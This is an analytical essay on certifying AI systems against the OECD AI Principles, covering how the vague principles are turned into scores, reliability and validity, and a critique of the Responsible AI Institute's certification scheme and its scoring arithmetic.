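# Certifying AI systems against the OECD principles, and whether checklists give real assurance

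## What the OECD principles say and what it means to certify against them

Certifying against the OECD AI Principles means examining an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and issuing a written statement that it meets the principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 member countries, publishes them as a standard for trustworthy AI. They were the first AI standard that governments agreed among themselves. Private and non-profit organisations offer the certificates, or have tried to. Usually, the developer answers a fixed list of questions, supplies documents and receives a score. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool, a regulator deciding whom to inspect, or a person refused a loan by an AI system might rely on the result. How much they can learn from it depends first on what the principles ask for and how much a certifier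 has to add before anyone can check whether a system meets them.

### The text and its history

The principles are the first half of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The second half covers national policy (research funding, skills, international co-operation) and has little bearing on certificates. The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019, from a draft begun by a group of more than 50 experts. In November 2023 it revised the definition of an AI system, partly to clarify that the definition covers generative AI. On 3 May 2024 it made wider revisions, adding wording on misinformation, misuse, environmental sustainability and people's ability to override or shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways.

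| Principle | What it asks, in plain words | Wording that leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Steer AI towards outcomes that are good for people and the planet, such as less inequality and a healthier environment | "proactively engage"; "such as" |
| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Respect people's rights at every stage, avoid discrimination, keep humans able to oversee the system, guard against misuse | "consistent with the state of the art"; "appropriate to the context" |
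| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | Tell people what a system can and cannot do and when they are dealing with one; explain its outputs; give those it harms enough information to challenge it | "meaningful information"; "where feasible and useful" |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Make systems that work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and bad conditions, and that people can override, repair or retire | "unreasonable" risks; "as appropriate"; "where technically feasible" |
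| 1.5 Accountability | Answer for how the system works, keep records of data and decisions, manage risk throughout | "based on their roles, the context, and their ability to act" |

An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding. It is a political commitment, and the OECD expects the governments that adhere to it to do their best to follow it. *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, lists 47 adherents, including the European Union, at the time of the 2024 update. The post defends the non-binding approach because it lets each country adapt the principles to its own conditions at its own pace.

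Wording the principles this generally is a sensible way to get 47 jurisdictions to sign, but it gives a certifier very little to work with. The text contains no threshold, test or pass mark. It doesn't set an error rate above which a system stops being robust, or a gap between groups above which it stops being fair. Three of the five principles tie what they require to the context and to the state of the art. Because the state of the art changes, a developer who did enough in 2024 may be doing too little in 2026 without having changed anything. The Council also underlined that the five principles are complementary and that readers should consider them as a whole, but it gave no rule for cases where two of them conflict.

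Even the boundaries between the principles have shifted. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) matches 74 kinds of regulatory requirement from around the world to the five principles. Giardini and Fritz had to redo the matching because the 2024 revision put risk management and traceability under accountability (1.5), whereas the 2019 text had dealt with both under robustness, security and safety (1.4). Accountability's share of the requirements rose to 32 percent and the share under robustness, security and safety fell, although the national rules had not changed. A certifier's scores for each principle would shift in the same way, which is one reason a certificate needs to state which version of the principles it refers to.

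### From principle to score

Getting from a principle to a number on a certificate takes three steps, and the OECD does none of them. First, somebody has to write a criterion, a requirement specific enough for two assessors to decide whether a system meets it. Second, somebody has to choose an indicator, something observable that an assessor will take as evidence that the system meets the criterion. Third, somebody has to turn the indicators into a score. A hypothetical bank that uses an AI system to decide on small loans can illustrate these steps for the third clause of principle 1.3, which covers explaining outputs.

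Under that clause, the bank should provide, "where feasible and useful", plain information on the data, factors, processes or logic behind a decision, so that the people affected can understand it. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a longer document for companies, suggests several possible explanations: the main factors in the decision, the determinant factors, the data or logic behind the specific outcome, or why a similar-looking case came out differently. These explanations give applicants different information. For example, an applicant who learns that income and payment history were the main factors still does not know which of them led to the rejection.

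Suppose the criterion now requires the bank to send every refused applicant a written notice naming the factors that counted most against them. Two people could then check whether the bank meets it. But this version omits the words about feasibility, which the bank may want restored. The OECD acknowledges in the same guidance that explainability can reduce accuracy, privacy or security for some types of system, and that it can be a heavy burden on small firms.

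The easiest indicator to check is the bank's template for the notice. A sample of fifty notices from the bank's files would be better, since it would show whether staff use the template. An assessor could do better still by giving the notices to refused applicants and asking what they would have to change to get the loan. This comes closest to the purpose of the clause but takes far more work than the other two.

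The score might run from 0 for no notice to 3 for a notice that applicants demonstrably understand. The scheme also needs a rule for questions that the bank declares inapplicable, because that rule can decide whether the bank passes. For example, a scheme might have ten questions worth up to three points each and a pass mark of 65 percent. Suppose the bank earns two points on each of nine questions and declares the tenth inapplicable because explanation is not feasible for its model. If the scheme drops the tenth question, the bank scores 18 out of 27, or 67 percent, and passes. If the scheme counts the question as zero, the bank scores 18 out of 30, or 60 percent, and fails. The OECD's text gives no reason to prefer either rule.

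### Reliability and construct validity

Psychologists faced this difficulty long ago with qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, and developed two criteria for judging a score. Reliability is how consistently the same procedure gives the same result when repeated. Construct validity is how well the score measures the quality it is named after. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied both ideas to fairness in computational systems, and they also apply to certificates.

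Jacobs and Wallach treat reliability as stability over time. For a certificate, it matters more whether two assessors would give the same system the same score. Raw agreement overstates this consistency because some of it is due to chance. Suppose two assessors each pass 80 systems out of 100 and reach the same verdict on 80 of the 100. If they had passed systems at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, measures only the agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. A scheme owner could publish kappa for its own assessors at modest cost.

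Validity takes more work to establish. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, sets out several of the components into which Jacobs and Wallach divide it, and the loan notice can illustrate them:

- Content validity: the measure covers every relevant aspect of the quality. A notice that gives reasons but no information for challenging the decision misses the fourth clause of principle 1.3.
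- Convergent validity: the scores correlate with other measurements of the same quality, for instance a comprehension test with applicants.
- Predictive validity: the scores predict something observable that ought to go with the quality, such as how often refused applicants manage to correct an error in their file.
- Hypothesis validity: the scores bear out what people already have good reason to believe, say that a model with five inputs is easier to explain than one with five thousand.

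Jacobs and Wallach regard validity as a matter of degree that depends on context, so a score that works well enough for loans may not work for hospital triage.

Reliability and validity can also conflict. Two assessors will nearly always agree on whether a template exists, but much less often on whether a notice is "meaningful". A scheme owner who wants consistent scores therefore has a reason to prefer documents, and each such choice makes the score a worse measure of what the applicant understands. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) gives a practical reason to distinguish unreliability from invalidity. If a measure is unreliable, the thinking behind it may be sound and only the proxies need replacing. If it is invalid, it may still be a decent measure of something else, as a score based on templates probably is of paperwork.

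Testing systems directly has the same problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation practice, and that Jacobs and Wallach showed fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated target. In the OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), Lee Tiedrich cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which found that current evaluations often fail to predict how a system performs in real use, because models produce inflated test results or because test conditions differ from real ones. Replacing the questionnaire with a laboratory test would improve the evidence but would not establish what it measures.

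### Who certifies, and what

The scheme owner writes the criteria, scoring rules and procedures. One example is the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that built a scored scheme on the OECD principles. A certifier applies the scheme, and certification is its written statement, as a third party, that a system, organisation or person meets the criteria. An audit is the examination of evidence that should precede certification. A company can also commission an audit for its own use and receive a report but no certificate. Accreditation is a formal check by a recognised body that the certifier is competent and impartial, not an assessment of the AI system.

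Under these definitions, one organisation can write the criteria, examine the documents and sign the certificate without any accreditation. The reader then has to trust that organisation at every step.

Certificates also differ in what they cover. A system certificate covers one AI system in a stated use, such as a specific version of a loan model used for a specific group of customers. A management-system certificate covers an organisation's procedures, such as whether a bank has an AI policy, assigns responsibility for AI and reviews its risks. Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, are of this second kind. A bank could hold one and keep thorough records, but still use a model that wrongly refuses people loans.

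Principle 1.4 of the OECD principles is largely about how systems behave, while most of principle 1.5 is about what organisations do. A certificate "against the OECD AI Principles" might therefore describe a product, a company or some blend of the two, and the buyer cannot tell which from the name alone.

### What the OECD provides, and what it endorses

The OECD has produced three things that a reader could mistake for a certification programme, one of which is its guidance for companies. Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, dates its publication to 19 February 2026. The guidance is voluntary and has six steps, which run from adopting policies, through finding and reducing harms, to tracking results, reporting on them and remedying the damage. The OECD gives dozens of practical examples for the steps but warns that they are "not meant to represent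 an exhaustive check list" and that some will not suit every situation. It also describes due diligence as a standard of improvement rather than perfection, which is hard to reconcile with a pass mark.

Questionnaires have a limited role in the guidance. The OECD suggests that a company unable to examine all its systems in depth might use a questionnaire to screen each new one, then study more closely any that show signs of high risk. The answers are thus a starting point for inquiry, whereas a certificate usually ends it. The OECD lists third-party audits as an option for tracking results. It also wants companies to make efforts to test the tools and metrics they use to measure risk, and a certifier's scoring sheet would have to meet the same demand. The document has no ready list of harms for a scheme owner to use. OECD Watch, a civil society network that lobbied for stronger text, called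 it a useful resource but complained that it fails to list the human rights, labour and environmental harms of AI.

The second is the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a public database of software, guidelines, standards and certifications. Developers and third parties submit entries, and an automated process adds popular code repositories, using ChatGPT to fill in fields such as the relevant OECD principle before a review. On the same page, the OECD says both that its Secretariat "vets submissions" and that the tools are "not vetted or endorsed". It is clearer in its formal disclosures, which state that it does not independently verify entries and that inclusion is not an endorsement or recommendation. Vendors have treated a listing as meaning more than that. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, announced its listed products as "approved tools", and the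 auditing firm BABL AI presents its listing as relevant to clients looking for trusted assurance providers.

The third is a questionnaire, which most resembles a certification scheme. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under the Hiroshima AI Process, and they later asked the OECD for a way to report on it. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counts 25 reports published in 2025 and another 31 between June and September 2026, after a second version of the questionnaire launched in late May.

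That version, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions in seven sections, most of them combining tick boxes with space for a description. It has no points or pass mark. The questions are about organisations, and the wording can work in their favour. For example, one question covers the information an organisation publishes "for any of your AI products", so a company with one well-documented product could tick the same boxes as a company that documents everything.

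Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear under the "HAIP Brand". They include Microsoft, OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in Korea. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff first check that the respondent comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question, and that the links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD may delist a respondent whose information proves inaccurate or whose conduct departs from its report, but someone has to discover the discrepancy first. On the page that carries the reports, the OECD says that recognition under the brand neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies compliance with the code.

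The OECD does not certify AI systems under any of these instruments, nor does it use them to endorse anyone else's certificates. The Recommendation instructs the OECD's Digital Policy Committee to develop guidance, host discussion, improve measurement for AI policy and report back to the Council, but it does not assign anyone to certify systems or accredit certifiers. The OECD's published index of progress on the Recommendation assesses countries, not AI systems. The licence for the 2026 guidance also forbids anyone who reuses the document from suggesting that the OECD endorses the use (OECD, 2026).

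Some of the OECD's publicity uses looser language. *Evolving with innovation* calls the principles "a critical checklist", and the post launching the OECD's guidance offers companies a "government-backed tool" for demonstrating that their systems deserve trust. Both posts say that the opinions are the authors' own, and neither creates a procedure for verifying such a demonstration.

Private bodies can still write their own criteria and name them after the OECD principles. Two of them could assess the same loan model, honestly follow their own criteria and reach opposite verdicts, and no one could tell from the OECD's text which was wrong.

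## How one scheme turned the principles into a score

The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit in Austin, Texas, wrote its own criteria, points and pass marks, and published enough of them for an outsider to redo the arithmetic. When it launched a trial version of its certification and changed its name from AI Global, it described the programme as over two years of work to "operationalize" the OECD's five principles. More than 200 specialists had helped, and the pilot partners included American Express, Deloitte and the health insurer Anthem. Over the following year the institute changed the dimensions, the evidence and the pass marks.

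### From the 2021 trial to the 2022 guidebook

In *RAI's certification process aims to prevent AIs from turning into HALs*, an article for the technology site Engadget, Tarantola (2021) reported that the trial version combined a questionnaire with a scan of the AI system. It scored the system on five dimensions: explainability, fairness, accountability, robustness against hacking or manipulation, and data quality and privacy. A developer needed 60 points for the basic certificate, 70 for silver and at least 90 for platinum, with gold in between.

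In June 2022 the institute published a white paper, a guidebook and a sample of its questions, which it called a preview in *Announcing the Release of Our Whitepaper, Certification Guidebook, and Scheme Sample*. The scheme now had six dimensions, 20 subdimensions and 89 scored questions. The Responsible AI Institute's *The Responsible AI Certification Program Guidebook* (2022) describes auditors putting the questions to the developer and requiring documents to support every answer. It doesn't describe a scan, which was the only part of the 2021 procedure that examined the system itself. Tarantola doesn't explain what the earlier scan measured, so it is hard to say how much the scheme lost without it.

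The thresholds also fell by ten points each, to 50 percent for the basic certificate, 60 for Silver, 70 for Gold and 80 for Platinum. The questions may have become harder, so certificates didn't necessarily become easier to earn. The guidebook also requires a system to earn at least half the available points in every dimension, a safeguard missing from Tarantola's account. If the 2021 scheme simply averaged its five dimensions, a system with full marks in four and zero in fairness would have scored 80, above the pass mark of 60.

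### What happened to the five principles

The five dimensions of 2021 differ from the OECD's five principles, though Tarantola calls them the "OECD principles". The institute dropped the first principle, on inclusive growth and the environment, and turned parts of the second into two dimensions. The 2022 version moved further from the OECD's list.

| OECD principle | Where it appears in the 2022 scheme | How close the match is |
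|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No dimension. Opportunities for workers whom the system displaces count under Bias and Fairness | Mostly absent |
| 1.2 Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Bias and Fairness; Consumer Protection; the Human-in-the-Loop part of System Operations | Partial: no subdimension for the rule of law or democratic values |
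| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | Explainability and Interpretability, including notification and recourse | Close |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Robustness: data drift, acceptance tests, contingency planning | Fairly close |
| 1.5 Accountability | Accountability: organisational governance and team governance | Fairly close |
| No single principle | The rest of System Operations: scope, fitness for purpose, relevance and quality of data | An addition |

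The scheme keeps some of the first principle's wording. When the Responsible AI Institute announced a certification pilot in 2022, its description of Bias and Fairness still included driving "inclusive growth to benefit people and the planet". But the three subdimensions of Bias and Fairness are bias impacts, bias training and bias testing, and none of the scheme's 20 subdimensions covers environmental effects. A certificate with this gap covers about four of the five principles. There is a reasonable case for the omission, because there is no obvious way to score what one hiring tool does for inclusive growth, and an employer choosing between two tools may not need to know.

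The Responsible AI Institute's *The Responsible AI Certification Program White Paper* (2022) describes the certification as "grounded in" the OECD principles and lists 17 other documents that informed it, from UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics to guidance from American bank regulators. "Grounded in" is a fair description of the scheme, but "certified against the OECD principles" would overstate the connection.

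### The published questions

Before the scored questions, the developer must answer screening questions to show that the necessary documents exist. Without those documents, the assessment cannot start. The developer then answers filtering questions about the type of system and the industry, so that the institute can add or remove scored questions. The institute removes questions that would otherwise go unanswered and subtracts their points from the total available. This is the more lenient of the two rules in the earlier loan example, but the institute tailors the list before the formal assessment begins, which gives the developer less room to avoid an awkward question.

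The Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Program Scheme Document (Sample)* (2022), a draft for systems used in human resources, contains eight of the 89 scored questions. In shortened form, they are:

| Dimension | Question | Points | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System Operations | Who provides the system, and who can modify it? | In-house and modifiable 5; in-house but fixed 3; third-party and modifiable 3; third-party and fixed 0 | System documentation |
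| System Operations | How much human support does the system have? | From 5 (full support for all aspects) to 0 (none) | System documentation |
| Explainability and Interpretability | Do mechanisms exist to tell people the reasons for an outcome? | Yes 3; no 0 | A brief description by the respondent |
| Explainability and Interpretability | Which remedies exist for errors? | 5 beside each of five remedies; none 0 | Documentation of the remedies |
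| Accountability | Has the developer reviewed the risks and responded to them? | Yes 5; no 0 | Records of risks and countermeasures |
| Consumer Protection | Does the developer tell people clearly how it uses their data? | Yes 3; no 0 | The information people receive |
| Bias and Fairness | Does a team member have expertise in employment discrimination? | Yes 3; no 0 | The team member's profile |
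| Robustness | Which safeguards cover rare and extreme cases? | 3 beside each of seven safeguards; none 0 | Documentation of analysis and safeguards |

None of the eight questions requires a measured result, such as how often the system rejects qualified women or how much its rankings change when an applicant rewords a CV. Only the question about human support concerns how the system runs, and it covers the degree of automation, not the quality of the decisions. The others are about ownership, staff, policies and procedures. Even on the robustness question, a system earns points for having been tested against attacks, whatever the tests found.

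Eight questions are a small sample, though the institute chose them as a cross-section. The institute's description of the Data Quality subdimension mentions the system's performance and accuracy, so some of the other 81 questions probably cover results. The guidebook refers readers to an appendix for the full list, but its table of contents lists none.

The institute justifies the question about who can modify the system by citing a hiring algorithm that favoured applicants named Jared who played lacrosse. An employer who can modify such an algorithm can fix it, but only after someone notices the problem. An auditor could look for the problem directly by changing the names and hobbies on a batch of CVs and running them through the system again, but the question requires only documentation.

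The scoring of that question also relies on a judgement that the OECD never made. An employer that builds a poor screening tool and can alter it gets five points, while one that buys a well-tested tool it cannot alter gets none. The institute argues that an internal team is easier to hold accountable and, citing research on product development from 2000, that internal teams adapt a system to the organisation's objectives more efficiently. Both claims may be true, but they are reasons to expect better management of the tool, and an applicant could still be worse off with the tool that scored five points.

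The fairness question has a better rationale. Someone who knows discrimination law might notice early that a job-matching platform relies on social media activity and so overlooks veterans or former prisoners, who may have little of it. But the evidence is a profile of the expert, which shows that the team had access to this knowledge but not whether the team used it.

For explanations, the minimum evidence is the developer's brief description of its own mechanism, which is even less than the refusal notice template in the loan example. Remedies require stronger evidence, because the auditor has to verify that each one is meaningful, for instance that notifications are clear and reach people widely. However, the answer sheet has no intermediate mark for a remedy that exists but works badly.

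Every question also has an "Other" box for answers that fit none of the options, and the auditor uses "best judgment" to score them. Two auditors could easily score the same answer differently. The institute trains its auditors in how to score, but the guidebook gives no figure for how often they agree.

### From answers to a level

Most answers earn 0, 1, 3 or 5 points, which the institute labels "Needs Improvement", "Satisfactory", "Good" and "Excellent". The labels are a poor guide to whether a system passes. If every question is worth up to five points, a system rated "Satisfactory" on all of them scores 20 percent and fails, while one rated "Good" on all of them scores 60 percent and earns a Silver certificate. A system with half its answers in each dimension rated "Excellent" and the other half "Needs Improvement" scores 50 percent and passes.

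A scheme owner could defend this by saying that "Satisfactory" practice shouldn't be enough for a certificate, but that defence is weaker because the scheme also certifies systems that need improvement on half the questions. An uneven record on safeguards may be worse than a mediocre one, because one missing safeguard can get somebody hurt.

The sample also doesn't specify whether points add up when a question allows several ticks. The institute says it scores questions out of 3 or 5, which suggests that one tick earns full marks. An employer whose only remedy for errors is to notify its own staff would then score as much as one that also tells applicants, takes the faulty system offline, accepts reports of harm and corrects the process. If the points add up, the same question is worth 25 points, more than eight times as much as the question about discrimination expertise.

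Bonus questions count only once a system has passed. They can then add to its score, which could move it up a level.

### How a strong score hides a weak one

The scheme divides the points a system has earned by the points available. If all six dimensions have the same number of points, this is the average of their percentages. Suppose one hiring tool scores 86 percent in five dimensions and 50 percent in Bias and Fairness. Its total is (5 × 86 + 50) / 6 = 80 percent, enough for Platinum. A second tool scores 79 percent in all six dimensions and gets Gold. An employer comparing the two logos would choose the first tool, even though an applicant worried about discrimination would prefer the second.

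Compensation occurs when a high score on one quality hides a low score on another. The amount depends on the rule for combining the scores. An ordinary average allows the most, because a point gained in explainability cancels out a point lost in fairness. A geometric mean, which multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root, allows less because it gives uneven scores a lower result than an ordinary average would. Using the lowest of the six as the overall score allows no compensation.

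| Rule | Tool with 86% in five dimensions and 50% in fairness | Tool with 79% in all six |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 80.0%, Platinum | 79.0%, Gold |
| Geometric mean | 78.6%, Gold | 79.0%, Gold |
| Lowest score | 50.0%, Certified | 79.0%, Gold |

The geometric mean narrowly reverses the order of the two tools. At these scores, gaining one point in fairness raises the result as much as gaining about 1.7 points in any other dimension (86 / 50), so developers would have more reason to work on their weakest area. A buyer who saw 78.6 percent still couldn't tell that fairness was at 50. The lowest-score rule would show the 50 but leave out the other five scores, so a tool with 50 percent in all six dimensions would get the same result as the first tool.

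The institute's minimum of 50 percent per dimension is a compromise between these rules. It prevents the worst cases, such as a zero in fairness hidden by full marks elsewhere, but it also means that a small difference in score near the minimum can decide the outcome. A tool with 86 percent in the other five dimensions gets Platinum if it scores 50 percent in fairness, but no certificate if it scores 49 percent. If the fairness dimension consisted of ten yes-or-no questions, a single answer would separate the two outcomes, which would make disagreements between auditors much more serious.

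The minimum also applies only to whole dimensions. If the three fairness subdimensions carried equal points, a developer could earn full marks for bias training, half marks for bias impacts and none for bias testing, and still score 50 percent on fairness. A tool that nobody had tested for bias could then hold a Platinum certificate, unless a screening question ruled it out. This seems to me the most damaging result of the scoring, because a tool could be certified without any points for bias testing, the subdimension most likely to involve evidence about the system.

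The institute has since rejected averaging in a related method, which rates the risk of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) describe the method in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. An agent gets 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts it in the high-risk tier. In their example, a decision-support tool averages only 1.42 but is rated high-risk because it handles regulated data and so scores 3 for data sensitivity. They argue that "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property". The framework rates risk, not quality, but the same reasoning would count against giving Platinum to a tool that scores 50 percent in fairness.

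Such a rule also makes a low-risk rating hard to get. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues rate as illustrations, four are high risk, three are medium and none is low. Even an autocomplete tool for programmers, whose suggestions have no effect until a person accepts them, is rated medium. They still use the average to separate low risk from medium, but it can't do so under their published rules, because an agent is low risk only if all twelve dimensions score 1, and then the average is always 1. They also concede that scoring is subjective, which matters more when one score decides the tier.

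### Weights that nobody chose

Giving each dimension equal points was an assumption. In the 2022 scheme, a dimension's weight is its share of the available points, which depends on how many questions it has and whether each is worth three or five points. The eight sample questions can illustrate this, although the weights in the full set of 89 will differ.

If one tick earns full marks on a question, the eight questions are worth 32 points. System Operations accounts for 10 of those points (31 percent) and Bias and Fairness for 3 (9 percent). If each tick adds points instead, the total rises to 70, of which Explainability and Interpretability accounts for 40 percent, Robustness for 30 percent, and Bias and Fairness for only 4 percent.

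A low weight makes a weakness easier to hide. With equal weights, a tool that scores 50 percent in fairness needs 86 percent everywhere else to reach Platinum. If fairness counts for 3 points out of 32, the tool needs about 83 percent everywhere else, and if it counts for 3 out of 70, about 81 percent.

A scheme owner can avoid this by setting the weights openly. *AURA* (2025), another framework for scoring the risks of AI agents, describes two options, weighting all dimensions equally or giving more weight to those that appear more often in the scoring. The institute's 2022 method works like the second. The guidebook doesn't explain why System Operations should get more weight than fairness, though there may be good reasons.

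The weights also vary by use and over time. The institute adapts the questions to each use, so Gold certificates for a lending system and a hiring system may rest on different weights. Its council approves changes to the questions every six months, and certificate holders don't have to meet new requirements until their next renewal.

### Renewal, suspension and disputes

Under the Responsible AI Institute's guidebook, the developer hires an auditor whom the institute has trained. The institute, which owns the scheme, also "accredits" the auditor itself instead of leaving that to an outside body. It expected an assessment to take up to 90 days after receiving the documents. The developer then gets a report with scores for every dimension and subdimension, while the public sees a logo and a level. A company that displays the logo on its website must describe the certified system and say that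 the certificate doesn't cover its other systems, which prevents a common misreading.

A certificate must be renewed every year, generally by the same auditing firm, which focuses on areas that were weak in the previous assessment. The new score replaces the old one, and a system that fails loses its certificate for at least six months. An annual check suits a product that changes slowly. The Responsible AI Institute now argues in *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* that changes in what an agent can do, rather than the calendar, should trigger a new review, because small additions can leave a system very different from the one assessed.

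The guidebook allows a certificate to be suspended only if renewal fails or a government regulator has established a clear link between the system and illegal or harmful activity. Complaints from applicants, patients or borrowers have no formal role.

Only the assessed organisation can dispute its result, and only once per assessment. The auditing firm that produced the result decides the dispute. If the firm takes longer than 120 days, the organisation wins automatically, so on a literal reading, a system that failed could be certified because its auditor was slow. Disputes that remain unresolved go to the institute.

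Developers also influence future questions. The institute tests proposed changes on real systems without telling the owner which questions are new, which is a sensible way to avoid rehearsed answers. Afterwards it asks the owner's opinion of the changes, and discards or reworks them if that opinion is negative. Owners seem more likely to object to a question that exposes a real weakness than to an easy one.

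### What became of the programme

By mid-2022 the Responsible AI Institute was seeking accreditation as a scheme owner from the Standards Council of Canada. According to the institute's white paper, the council was formally reviewing the scheme for automated lending, and a joint review with the American National Standards Institute and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service was to follow. The institute had developed the scheme with an unnamed financial institution, which meanwhile set up a new governance structure for AI and expanded its checks on models. The white paper gives no figures on whether the financial institution's lending decisions changed.

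The Responsible AI Institute and the council also announced a pilot for a different kind of certificate. The institute said the pilot would develop an accreditation programme for AI management systems, using the draft of what became ISO/IEC 42001. Even if it had succeeded, the pilot would not have shown whether a score of 80 percent on the 89 questions was a meaningful measure of a hiring tool.

The Responsible AI Institute's later badges refer to other standards. The software company Blackbaud holds one that covers 74 controls from four frameworks: an IEEE standard on ethical design, Google's responsible AI practices, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and ISO/IEC 42001. The chip maker AMD earned another for organisational governance.

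The current programme is called TrustX. The Responsible AI Institute's *From AI Ambition to AI Assurance* lists six frameworks behind the programme's score, including the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and American guidance on banks' models, but not the OECD principles. The institute contrasts TrustX with a "generic checklist" and promises to confirm that controls exist and work. It offers TrustX to its members, and it does the validation and issues the badge itself, whereas the 2022 scheme left the assessment to separate auditing firms. The page names no body that accredits the institute for this role.

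For healthcare, the Responsible AI Institute has brought in an outside check on its method. Its *TrustX* lists the institute as developer of the score and a University of Cambridge laboratory as the partner for evaluation methods and peer-reviewed validation. If published, the laboratory's results could provide evidence that the 2022 documents lack, such as whether higher scores go with fewer failures.

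On 10 November 2026 the Responsible AI Institute (2026) announced the TrustX Assurance Lab, which tests whether AI agents stay within defined boundaries. This shifts assessment from scoring documents to observing behaviour, and brings back the direct examination of the system that the 2022 guidebook had left out. The tests mainly address the OECD's fourth principle, on robustness, security and safety, and can miss other problems, such as an agent that stays within its permissions but ranks job applicants unfairly.

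### Adigital's narrower certificate

The Spanish digital-economy association Adigital also offers a certificate that draws on the OECD's work. Developers answer a questionnaire and upload evidence to an online platform, according to *Algorithmic Transparency Certification for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools. The questions cover six areas: data sources, datasets, model building and selection, processing and harm reduction, security and access to information, and monitoring after release.

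Adigital's certificate concentrates on transparency and explainability, so its name is narrower than "responsible AI" and a buyer is less likely to take it as proof that a system is fair. A strong result in one of its six areas might still offset a weak result in another, for example if thorough data records could make up for poor monitoring. The catalogue entry gives no points, weights or pass mark, so a buyer could not tell from it whether this is possible.

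## Three views on whether such certificates can mean anything

Certification against the OECD principles may be worth attempting even though one scheme's scoring has problems. Supporters say even a flawed certificate helps, because buyers otherwise have little besides the developer's word. Critics reply that the principles are too broad to certify, and that trying produces paperwork that shields developers. Many audit researchers accept part of both arguments. They think a certificate can be informative if it makes a narrow, tested claim and the assessor is independent of the developer.

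### The market for lemons

The case for certification comes from economics. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a "market for lemons" (American slang for bad used cars). Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only what an average car is worth, which is too little for the owners of good cars, so they stop selling. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*. They argue that a developer that pays for safety teams and outside testing can't charge more for its product, because a careless rival can use the same marketing language.

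Suppose half the diagnostic tools on the market are carefully tested and half are carelessly tested. A hospital would pay $100,000 for a carefully tested tool and $60,000 for a carelessly tested one, but it can't tell them apart, so it pays the average, $80,000. If a carefully tested tool costs $85,000 to build, its developer loses money on every sale and leaves the market. Only the carelessly tested tools remain, and they sell for $60,000.

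A certificate can repair this market even if it is often wrong, but only up to a certain error rate. Suppose certification costs a developer $5,000, and every careful tool passes, as do a third of the careless ones. Three-quarters of the certified tools are then careful, so a hospital would pay $90,000 for one, which exactly covers the careful developer's costs. If half of the careless tools passed, hospitals would pay only about $86,700 and the careful developers would leave again. To know whether a real scheme is accurate enough, a buyer would need an independent way of finding out how many bad systems it passes.

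The supporters' full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Buyers, regulators and investors cannot see whether an AI system is fair, safe or carefully built.
2. They therefore cannot reward developers who spend money on these qualities.
3. A credible mark would reveal the difference, so careful developers could charge more or win more contracts.
4. Other industries have marks of this kind, and most of the components of one for AI already exist.
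5. Certification is therefore worth starting now and improving later.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues support the second premise with a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. Of these, 73 percent agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The survey is small and records opinions, but it is consistent with the idea that buyers would reward quality if they could see it.

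Papakonstantinou and colleagues think that relying on developers to publish what they know about their systems, instead of on certification, punishes honesty. A developer that documents a weakness gives regulators, competitors and people with legal claims something to use against it, while one that publishes little avoids that risk. Buyers also cannot verify what they read.

### What a certifier can see that a buyer can't

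*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) explains why a third party could do better. Outsiders can detect some qualities, such as bias, only after many observations. The paper calls these credence attributes. A person refused a loan can't tell from a single refusal whether the bank's model is biased, but a certifier with ten thousand decisions might. Other qualities, such as whether the developer tested the model before release, can't be observed from outside at all. The paper calls these Potemkin attributes, and only someone with inside access can check them.

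They also describe two ways in which certification fails. The first is decoupling, when the certificate misdescribes what the holder does. For example, a bank has a template for explaining refusals, but its staff never send it. The second is "means-ends decoupling", when the holder meets every criterion but the criteria don't achieve their purpose. In this case, the bank sends the notice to every applicant it refuses, but they still don't know why they were refused.

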